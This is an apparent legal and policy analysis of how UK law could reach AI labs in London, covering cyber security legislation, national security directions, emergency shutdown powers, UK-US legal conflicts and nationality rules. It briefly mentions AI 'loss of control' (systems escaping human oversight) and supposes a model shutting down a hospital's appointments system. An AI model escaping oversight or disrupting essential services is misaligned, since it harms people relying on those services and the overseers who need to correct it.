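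Google's data centre at Waltham Cross almost certainly qualifies, because Google spent $1 billion on it and it would be very hard to spend that much on a data centre that draws less than ten megawatts. The Google company that operates it would have to protect the building, the power and cooling, and the systems that control them. The guards and locks would help protect model weights stored there, but the duties would not determine which researchers in King's Cross may open the files.

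Google's cloud business may matter more for the weights. When a company rents access to Gemini through Google Cloud, the model runs on systems that the cloud service relies on, so the duty to protect those systems should cover that copy. An unreleased version on a separate research cluster would be harder to bring under that duty. But Google DeepMind relies on Google's common security infrastructure, so a regulator could argue that a weakness in a shared login system threatens the cloud as well as the research.

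| Part of the London operation | Closest category | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's offices in King's Cross | Data centre | No, they use far too little power |
| DeepMind Technologies' research for Google | Critical supplier | Possible in theory, but a failure would rarely disrupt an essential service |
| Waltham Cross | Data centre | Almost certainly |
| Gemini, rented through Google Cloud | Cloud computing | Probably, for the systems that run the service |
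| Anthropic or OpenAI selling a model to a British power company | Critical supplier | Only if a regulator designates the company |

Anthropic and OpenAI would be most likely to come under the bill as suppliers. If a power company bought Claude directly from Anthropic and used it to help run the grid, a regulator could consider designating Anthropic, even though the company is in San Francisco. The position would be different if the power company bought software from a British firm that rents Claude, because Anthropic would then be a supplier's supplier with no direct contract with the power company. Amendment 15A in the Lords would have let regulators look beyond immediate contractual suppliers (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). This would have affected AI developers considerably, because they sell many of their models through other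 companies.

Members of both Houses worried about failures that spread through shared suppliers. In a Commons committee on 5 February 2026, MPs considered an amendment to use a "critical risk threshold" to cap how many customers one managed service provider could serve (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). A fault in an AI model used by thousands of organisations could spread in much the same way. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill covered AI products, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

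### National security directions

The strongest power in the bill lets the Secretary of State order a regulated company to act against a particular threat. Under clause 43 as introduced, the Secretary of State can use this power only if a compromise of the company's systems, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk, and the order must be necessary and proportionate. When ministers introduced the bill, they gave the examples of ordering companies to monitor their systems more closely and to isolate high-risk ones. Ministers could also restrict the use of particular equipment or make a company bring in outside experts.

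A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet as a whole, 10% would be about $35 billion, twice the maximum under the National Security and Investment Act.

Ministers can give such orders only to companies that the bill regulates. If MI5 learned that foreign hackers had broken into the systems that run Waltham Cross and were looking for Gemini's weights, the Secretary of State could order Google to disconnect those systems and let specialists examine them. If the same foreign spy agency had instead recruited a researcher in King's Cross to copy weights from Oregon, that might not threaten any regulated service, in which case ministers would have to rely on the police. Ministers' best argument for an order would be that the researcher's account gave the spies a way into Google's cloud.

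The government proposed changes to these powers in August 2026, while the bill was in the Lords. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, tabled an amendment that describes directions as available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", which may be wider than a threat to a company's own systems. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that ministers were also considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. Such a power could let them forbid a hospital to use a certain company's AI model. The order would apply to the hospital, so the developer could continue its research.

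Parliamentary oversight is important because a direction might stay secret. On 10 February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament could have some way to scrutinise directions even when ministers had redacted them for national security reasons. The minister answered "Yes", but two weeks later, after receiving a letter, Spencer raised the matter again in a point of order (Hansard, 2026). Without such scrutiny, the public and most MPs might never learn that ministers had changed who could reach a London lab's data centre.

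### The AI amendment of 19 October

The AI minister prepared Parliament for an AI clause on 12 October. He told MPs that the government was considering how the bill's regime could protect essential services against AI cyber attacks and "loss of control", meaning AI systems that escape human oversight (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He mentioned reporting near misses, reducing AI risks across organisations and investigating AI incidents.

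The government tabled its amendment a week later. It said the clause would help it understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so companies would not learn their detailed duties from the clause alone. A government factsheet published on 3 November reportedly limits the clause to incidents in essential services.

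Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader clause, one that would give the government powers over AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith says the government would have very broad discretion to inspect these companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, and that companies that refused could face sanctions. Smith also argues that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier.

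Smith is probably right about geography. The bill already covers critical suppliers wherever they are, and a clause about AI incidents would be of little use if it applied only within the UK, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. But a developer becomes a critical supplier only if a regulator designates it and its failure could cause serious disruption, so one power company's use of its model is not enough.

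The government's account of the powers' purpose seems more convincing. It fits Narayan's statement, which concerned essential services throughout, and the structure of the bill, in which every duty depends on some regulated service. Later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of advanced models, which would have been odd if the government had just asked Parliament for a general power to impose it.

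Smith's warning about discretion is still partly valid, because ministers will set the details by regulation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. They might interpret an "incident" to include a near miss in a laboratory, or require tests before a model reaches a hospital. A company that objected would then have to argue in court that the regulations went beyond what the clause allows.

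The clause appears to cover a case in which a hospital in Leeds uses a version of Gemini to manage its computer network and the model shuts down the appointments system. Investigators might ask Google how the model works and what tests it had passed. If a team in King's Cross had helped build that version, its researchers might have to help answer. The clause would probably not apply if a thief copied the model's weights without disrupting an essential service.

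The government also barred British authorities from sharing information under the bill with foreign partners outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American agencies could therefore still receive details of a break-in at Waltham Cross through official channels.

### Votes and progress through Parliament

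The Commons finished its main debates on the bill on 16 June 2026, four days after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. One of the three amendments MPs voted on would have required the government to publish a strategy on the risks of foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, and to support British alternatives. It lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

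The Lords held their first main debate on the bill on 14 July and then went through it in committee. Because the government added the AI clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The later factsheet suggests that the clause stayed in the bill after that debate.

The bill does not appear to have become law by 7 December 2026. The Commons must approve any changes the Lords make before the bill can receive Royal Assent. Travers Smith notes that even then, many of the main reforms will need secondary legislation to take effect. A London lab therefore has no new duty under the bill today.

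### Emergency shutdown powers

Several members of Parliament wanted powers aimed more directly at AI. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a Commons amendment on powers for an "AI security or operational emergency". Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer system had been compromised and that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this. The definition covered AI systems that acted on their own as well as those that people misused.

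In September, peers called for similar emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). By then, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse.

A shutdown power would work well for a model running at Waltham Cross, because British officials could go to the site and, if necessary, have the electricity cut off. It would be much less effective for a model in Oregon, because Google could serve British customers from there and the computers' location would not matter to an attacker. Ministers could tell British hospitals to stop using the model, or tell internet companies to block it, but they could not physically turn it off. Critics quoted by Kelly argued separately that British firms also need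 to rely less on foreign technology.

Neither power would do much to prevent theft. Once a foreign state has a copy of the weights, turning off the original only cuts off its lawful users. Peers who wanted wider security standards came closer to addressing theft. One Lords amendment would have required ministers to review which "strategically important entities" outside the rules should come under them, based on how an attack would affect the economy or society. That test might suit a large AI lab better than the present categories, although a review alone would impose no duty on anyone.

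### Whether Britain should compel AI developers

In October, ministers sounded ready to pass new laws. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office press release on the new measures. In the same release, he told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. He told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess those risks, and that it needed its own expertise, stronger defences and the ability to respond when things went wrong.

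On 29 November the directors of the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned the prime minister about the risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

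AISI's assessment supports giving government experts reliable access to new models, but it also suggests limits to what a compulsory test could achieve. Testers can find a dangerous ability and warn people about it. But if nobody can reliably prove that a more powerful model is safe, passing a government test would not prove it either. Security duties avoid part of this difficulty, because an inspector can check who has access to a file without understanding everything the model might do.

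Burnham's main answer was an international agreement. He called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a deal in 2027 through the G20 group of large economies. An agreement that included the United States and China would cover far more of the world's advanced AI than any British law. But it would depend on two governments that compete over the technology, and British ministers cannot set the timetable.

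In a BBC interview on 6 December, Reynolds argued against Britain acting alone. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He argued that a British law would have limited effect because so much advanced AI development takes place in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Such a law could also cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

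There is some evidence that companies delay products in Europe. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no general AI law, so its 7% must come from other rules, such as data protection, or from commercial decisions. The EU has such a law, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. That difference is at best a rough guide, because delaying one leading model could matter more than delaying ten minor ones.

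Reynolds's argument is also much stronger against rules on products than against rules on premises. If Britain required a test before release, an American developer could avoid it by launching everywhere else first. A duty to vet staff and guard model weights in King's Cross would be harder to avoid. Refusing to sell a model to British customers would not remove the duty, so the developer would have to move hundreds of researchers or cut off their access. A badly designed duty might still persuade companies to hire elsewhere.

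Avoiding legislation does not guarantee access to new models either. American decisions restricted Britain's access in June and September 2026, and no British AI law had provoked them. Reynolds could fairly reply that a new law would give companies another reason to withhold models from Britain, and that a country with few advanced models of its own has little to bargain with.

If Parliament made testing compulsory, AISI would be in a difficult position because it depends on developers' cooperation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Developers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. If those scientists could recommend a fine, company lawyers would probably want to check every answer. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving enforcement to a separate regulator, as it already does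 in cyber security, where the NCSC advises and other bodies inspect and fine.

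## When UK and US orders conflict

No AI developer has yet had to choose publicly between a British order and an American one, but companies in other industries have. In 1982 the United States tried to stop factories in Britain from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and British ministers forbade four companies to comply. In 2025 Britain gave Apple a secret order about its customers' encrypted data, and the US government objected.

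### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was planning a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. French, German, Italian and British companies had contracts to supply the compressors to push the gas along. All of them relied on General Electric's American patents for a crucial part, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982). The Reagan administration feared that its allies would come to depend on Soviet gas and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology with military uses. European governments wanted the gas and the work for their factories.

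After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could no longer ship its rotors to Europe, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make them. On 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign companies under American licences (Reagan Library, 1982).

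The ban now covered John Brown Engineering, which built turbines at Clydebank in Scotland. The company was British and had no American parent, so the US claim over it rested on the American technology in its turbines. Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, told the House of Lords that this was "repugnant in international law", according to Hansard (1982). He also had a practical reason to object, because the ban put British jobs at stake. Another peer put the number at about 3,000, and unemployment in Clydebank was close to 20%.

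### The 1980 blocking law

A blocking law lets a state forbid people under its jurisdiction from obeying another state's orders. Britain's main one, still in force, is the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*, which Parliament passed largely because of American antitrust cases against British companies.

Before using the Act, the Secretary of State must conclude that another country has taken or proposed measures to control international trade. The measures must apply to things that people doing business in the UK do outside that country, and must damage or threaten the UK's trading interests. "Trade" includes any business activity, so research for a paying customer counts. The Secretary of State then makes an order applying the Act to those measures. Either House of Parliament can annul the order.

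The order allows the Secretary of State to direct people in the UK who carry on business there not to comply with the foreign requirement, but it forbids nothing by itself. Knowingly disobeying a direction is a crime punishable only by a fine. A company formed outside the UK commits no offence by anything it does abroad.

Cockfield made his order on 30 June 1982, citing parts of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS uses today. He waited until 2 August to give directions, while the government tried to negotiate. The directions went to John Brown Engineering, Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (United Kingdom) and AAF. The last three were British subsidiaries of American companies, as DeepMind Technologies is now. All four had signed their contracts before the American embargo, and Cockfield told the Lords that he had limited the directions to them to avoid escalating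 the dispute.

The directions did not protect the companies from American penalties. When European companies shipped their equipment anyway, the United States barred them from receiving American goods. The first penalties, against companies in France, covered goods of every kind, but Washington soon narrowed them to oil and gas equipment and technology. A newspaper report of 3 September in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, describes John Brown's equipment being loaded onto a Soviet freighter while the company waited for the narrower penalties. The 1980 Act has no scheme to compensate companies for losses caused by obeying a direction. A government letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation discusses John Brown's request for compensation and says ministers had given the direction in the national interest.

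The French case is even closer to Google DeepMind's position. Dresser France belonged to Dresser Industries of Dallas, which told the subsidiary to stop work on its compressors. The French government ordered it to deliver them, and it did. The US government then cut the subsidiary off from American technology, and it reportedly lost access to engineering data on the group's computer in Pittsburgh. The French government could order the delivery of compressors in France, but it could not restore that access.

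Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, and would tighten controls on strategic exports. France denied joining any such agreement. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told MPs that lifting the sanctions would free John Brown from "heavy penalties", according to Hansard (1982). The existing pipeline contracts went ahead, and neither the UK nor the US gave up its view of the law.

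In June 1983 ministers applied the Act to American antitrust measures through the *Protection of Trading Interests (US Antitrust Measures) Order 1983*, and in 1992 they used it against American rules that stopped US-owned companies in Britain from trading with Cuba. Britain also kept a 1996 European regulation that forbids compliance with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but that regulation does not cover export controls on AI.

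### Apple's encrypted data

The second dispute began with a British order. Apple's iCloud stores customers' photographs, documents and backups on Apple's servers. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for most of this data on customers' own devices, so Apple cannot read it even with a warrant.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* (2025). Such a notice requires a communications company to keep the technical means to carry out warrants. The exact terms of the January notice are secret, but it reportedly covered Apple users in any country, including the United States (Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption*).

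Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK in February but kept it elsewhere. It told customers it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks the withdrawal effectively amounted to compliance, but that may be true only of this feature. Apple still encrypts 15 kinds of iCloud data end-to-end by default, and the campaign group Privacy International warns in *The Second Order* that the first notice may have covered more than the withdrawn feature.

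American politicians objected to the demand mainly because it threatened Americans' data. President Trump compared it to something you hear about with China. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and a British official told the Financial Times in July 2025 that the matter had annoyed the vice president. On 19 August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to American citizens' protected data.

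Reuters reported in *UK makes new attempt to access Apple cloud data, FT reports* that the Home Office issued a second notice in September, limited to British users' data. Privacy International points out in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that nobody has explained whether "British" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. British officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order.

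Apple had challenged the first notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new claim against the narrower notice in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

The UK government still refused to confirm that it had given Apple any notice, but it had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff while forbidding the company to discuss the details with Congress. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), two members of Congress complained to the tribunal in September that Britain was interfering with the US separation of powers.

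On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the notice's existence could be made public. The judges found that anyone with a passing interest already knew about it, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026). The government then said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) records that the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

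American pressure appears to have narrowed the British order without ending it. Similarly, in 1982 the United States gave up its controls on factories in Europe but obtained promises of tighter rules on trade with the Soviet Union. If these cases are a guide, Washington would probably tolerate a British rule on who may enter an office in King's Cross more easily than one on how Google uses a server in Oregon.

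### Why the Apple power fits AI models badly

Ministers might want to use the same power on an AI lab, because it is secret and can apply to companies abroad. It comes from Part 9 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Parliament wrote the Act to govern how police and intelligence agencies obtain communications and data, so it gives them powers over the companies that carry and store messages.

A technical capability notice can go only to a postal or telecommunications operator, or to someone planning to become one. UK Parliament defined "telecommunications operator" broadly to include anyone who offers people in the UK a service for sending or storing communications, and anyone who controls a communications system that is at least partly in the country. Google qualifies through Gmail. A chatbot provider probably does too, because the Act's definition of communication includes signals between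 a person and a thing. The company that runs the office network in King's Cross may also qualify.

The restriction on a notice's purpose is a bigger obstacle. The Secretary of State must consider the notice necessary to ensure that an operator can help with warrants or demands for communications data, and a senior judge must approve it. Ministers could therefore require Google to remain able to hand over a suspect's conversations with Gemini. They could not use a notice solely to make Google vet its researchers or keep a working model in Britain, because neither is related to carrying out a warrant.

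The Act partly covers model weights. Some of its warrants let agencies hack into equipment to obtain any kind of information, which could include a model file, and a notice could require an operator to be able to help. These powers would give the agencies access to the weights but would not protect the weights from anyone else. The Act also does not let ministers enforce that type of notice in court against a company outside the UK.

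The Act also provides for national security notices, which are less tied to warrants. The Secretary of State can use one to require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take any steps he or she considers necessary for national security, if they are proportionate and a judge approves. If the company running the lab's network is an operator, ministers could try to make it secure the systems through which staff reach the weights. That would stretch the power, whose listed uses are helping the intelligence services and dealing with emergencies. No such notice to an AI lab is public, but the recipient could not reveal one without permission.

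Apple's response suggests another limit, because an operator can sometimes satisfy an order by withdrawing the service. A lab that disliked a British security notice might therefore move the affected project to California. While ministers review a notice at a company's request, the Act bars the company from making changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants, but this rule would rarely stop it from moving a research team.

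### Forbidding DeepMind to obey a US order

If BIS sent Google the kind of order it sent Anthropic in June 2026, and ministers wanted DeepMind's foreign staff to keep working, the 1980 Act would be well suited to part of the problem. An export control letter is a measure for controlling international trade, and an order that stopped most of a lab's research would clearly threaten British trading interests. Ministers have already used the Act against the EAR and have given directions to American-owned companies.

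Ministers would need to give the direction to the right company. The Act lets them forbid a person to comply with a requirement imposed on *that person*. If BIS wrote only to Google LLC, DeepMind Technologies could argue that it was following its parent's instructions, not complying with American law. Ministers would reply that the EAR also apply directly to a British company that holds American technology. This reply would be strong if BIS had threatened the British company with penalties, but weaker if Google had only changed the lab's permissions. Ministers would also need to give a direction to the company that employs the researchers, which appears to be a different one.

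The Act is harder to apply to Google LLC. The company would have to be "in the United Kingdom" to receive a direction, and a lawyer might argue that it isn't, even if it does business there. Because it is American, it could also close London accounts from California without committing an offence under the Act, though a London manager who knowingly closed them in breach of a direction could be committing one.

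How much a direction achieved would depend on where the model was stored. John Brown could defy the embargo because it had the turbines in Scotland. If the weights are in Oregon, DeepMind's researchers could not obey a direction to carry on once Google had closed their accounts. Ministers would have more influence over a copy at Waltham Cross, but only if staff in Britain could run it without Google's shared login system. A condition under the NSI Act requiring such a copy to be kept in Britain would help, if ministers had a suitable deal to attach it to.

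| American action | Could ministers forbid compliance under the 1980 Act? | What this would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| BIS forbids DeepMind Technologies to send a British-trained model to Zurich | Yes | A good deal, if London staff control a copy |
| BIS orders Google LLC to close London accounts on an Oregon server | No, because Google acts inside the US | Nothing |
| BIS orders Google LLC to restrict a copy stored at Waltham Cross | Probably, for the British companies and their staff | Little, if California can lock the copy remotely |
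| A US regulator demands files that exist only in London | Yes, if handing them over would harm UK security or infringe its sovereignty | British staff could not lawfully send the files |
| The White House asks Google to keep a model from AISI | Probably not, because a request is not a requirement | Nothing |

The fourth case comes under a separate part of the Act, which covers demands from a foreign court or authority for business documents outside its territory. The Act defines a document as any record or device that stores material, which seems wide enough to include a file of model weights. It also treats a request for documents as a requirement if the authority could have made it compulsory. The Act has no similar rule for trade restrictions, so an informal request to withhold a model from British testers would probably fall outside it.

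If DeepMind obeyed a British direction, the US Commerce Department could cut it off from American technology, as it did John Brown in 1982, but if it obeyed Washington instead, a British court could fine it. American courts are sometimes lenient with a company that a foreign government has compelled to act, but the 1982 penalties suggest that DeepMind could not count on this. Alphabet could avoid the problem by moving the work out of Britain, the outcome ministers would most want to prevent.

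Ministers might therefore use the Act mainly to strengthen their position in negotiations. They could make the first order, which forbids nothing, and require British companies to report any American demands. Cockfield left about a month between his order and his directions for much the same reason. In a dispute over AI, however, Google could lock out the London office on the first afternoon, before negotiations had achieved anything.

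### Excluding staff by nationality

An American order can also conflict with ordinary UK employment law. Suppose Google's managers in London respond to a BIS order by letting only US citizens and US permanent residents use a new model. British and Indian researchers without that status would lose access to their work.

Under the Equality Act 2010, race includes nationality. An employer who treats someone worse because of their nationality discriminates directly, and normally cannot justify this by showing a good reason. Both researchers would have a claim, and the British one could argue that the employer favoured Americans in London. Compensation has no upper limit. The rule about permanent residents complicates the comparison slightly, but a researcher from London would still have lost access because they were not an American citizen.

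A sympathetic motive is not a defence to direct discrimination. In *Amnesty International v Ahmed* (2009), the charity had refused to appoint a woman of northern Sudanese origin as its Sudan researcher because it feared that her origin would endanger her and make the charity seem biased. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was direct discrimination. It also rejected the charity's argument that health and safety law had required the refusal. Google would have a weaker argument than Amnesty, because it would be obeying American law.

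The Act has a national security exception in section 192, which allows a person to act to safeguard national security if the act is proportionate to that purpose. The section doesn't specify which country's security counts. The natural reading is the UK's, but Google could cite *Rehman* (2001), an immigration case in which the House of Lords accepted that threats to other countries can indirectly harm British security. An order to keep a powerful hacking model from foreign spies might fit that reasoning.

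Proportionality would be much harder to prove. Google would have to explain why it excluded a British researcher with security clearance but admitted an unvetted American. A tribunal might accept a nationality rule for a small project where the danger was specific, but probably not for most of the lab, especially if British ministers opposed the American order.

Ministers could solve much of this problem for Google. Schedule 23 of the Equality Act allows employers to discriminate by nationality under British legislation, or under arrangements that a minister has approved. An American order does not count as British legislation, but a minister could approve Google's plan for complying with it. The government would then have to choose publicly between protecting the researchers and keeping the project in London. The exception covers nationality but not ethnic or national origin, so it would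 not allow Google to exclude British citizens because they were born in China.

Google might also argue that the American order made nationality a genuine requirement of the job, for which the Act has another exception. That argument could work for a narrowly defined role, but the exception was clearly not meant to let an employer exclude nearly everyone already doing the work.

### How British defence companies manage

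British defence companies have faced this problem for decades under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military equipment and technical information. Under the ITAR, showing controlled information to an employee abroad counts as sending it to every country where that person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. Showing it to a British engineer at a Lancashire factory who was once an Iranian citizen could therefore create a licensing problem.

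BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, warns job applicants that their nationality, previous nationalities and place of birth may limit the roles they can perform. Companies can name employees' nationalities in an American licence application, or divide work so that some staff never see controlled information. Dividing work this way is legally risky if managers sort people by passport alone. In Australia, state tribunals gave several defence companies temporary exemptions from discrimination law so that they could comply with the American rules.

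The United States made this easier in 2011. A foreign company with permission to hold ITAR information can now usually share it with regular employees of other nationalities if they have security clearance from their host government. Alternatively, the company can have them sign a confidentiality agreement and screen them for close contacts with restricted countries, such as regular travel there or continuing ties to officials, but nationality alone does not disqualify them.

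Google could use a similar approach in London, with different legal risks for each rule.

| Who may use the model in London | Risk under the Equality Act |
|---|---|
| Only Americans | High, because this is direct discrimination |
| Nobody, including Americans | Low, because the rule depends on the office and applies to everyone there |
| Only staff with UK security clearance | Moderate, because clearance is harder for recent immigrants, but Google could justify it for sensitive work |
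| Only staff without close ties to hostile governments | Moderate, because it affects some nationalities more, but Google could justify careful individual checks |

The last two rules could discriminate *indirectly*, by applying to everyone but putting some groups at a disadvantage. Employers can defend such rules as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Checking individuals also provides better security than a passport rule, since Linwei Ding's employer would have learned more from his work for a Chinese start-up than from his nationality.

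The EAR contain similar relief for some permanent employees of foreign companies that may lawfully hold American technology. The June order against Anthropic included no such relief, so Google would first need BIS to accept clearance or screening in place of a nationality rule. BIS could do this in the letter itself, and the change would remove most of the conflict with British law.

### What UK-US agreements cover

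The two governments have already removed many of these conflicts for military technology. Under AUKUS, their security partnership with Australia, the United States has exempted much defence trade between the three countries from ITAR licences since September 2024. The exemption applies only to approved users and excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. Britain created a corresponding general licence for its own exports.

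AUKUS includes work on military AI, so the exemption could cover a targeting model that an approved British company built for a weapon. Being an AI model is not enough to bring Gemini under the exemption, because the ITAR apply to items on the American munitions list and a general-purpose commercial model comes under the EAR. If Google adapted Gemini specifically for a weapon, that version might come under the ITAR instead.

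In April 2024, BIS separately removed many EAR licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia to support AUKUS. This makes it easier to export ordinary dual-use technology, but the controls on dangerous users and uses remained in place, including the section that Commerce cited against Anthropic. In January 2025, BIS still required a licence or a conditional exception to send the most advanced model weights to London. Britain's membership of AUKUS did not protect British users in June 2026 either.

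American law used to stop American communications companies from giving customers' messages directly to British police. The 2022 UK-US Data Access Agreement removes that obstacle for investigations of serious crime, provided Britain does not target Americans or people in the United States. JURIST reported concerns that the first Apple notice had breached the agreement. The agreement neither requires nor forbids companies to be able to decrypt data, which left room for the separate British notice.

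The agreement covers data that a company holds for its users, so British police could not use it to demand Google's own research files. They could perhaps use it to recover stolen model weights from the cloud account of a thief in London. The agreement does not give either government the power to decide who may work on a model.

Agreements on AI itself are much weaker. The two governments' testing institutes promised in 2024 to share access to models, but that promise did not prevent the White House's request in September 2026. The Technology Prosperity Deal, a 2025 memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, was not binding, and the United States reportedly suspended it within three months over a trade dispute.

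The defence arrangements are a practical model for a better agreement. The two governments could approve particular labs, agree on security standards for their model weights and accept each other's security clearances for staff. BIS could then exempt those labs' London employees from future orders, and Britain could promise to keep the models from reaching restricted countries. Google would have to accept outside checks in return. No such agreement for commercial AI appears to be in force.
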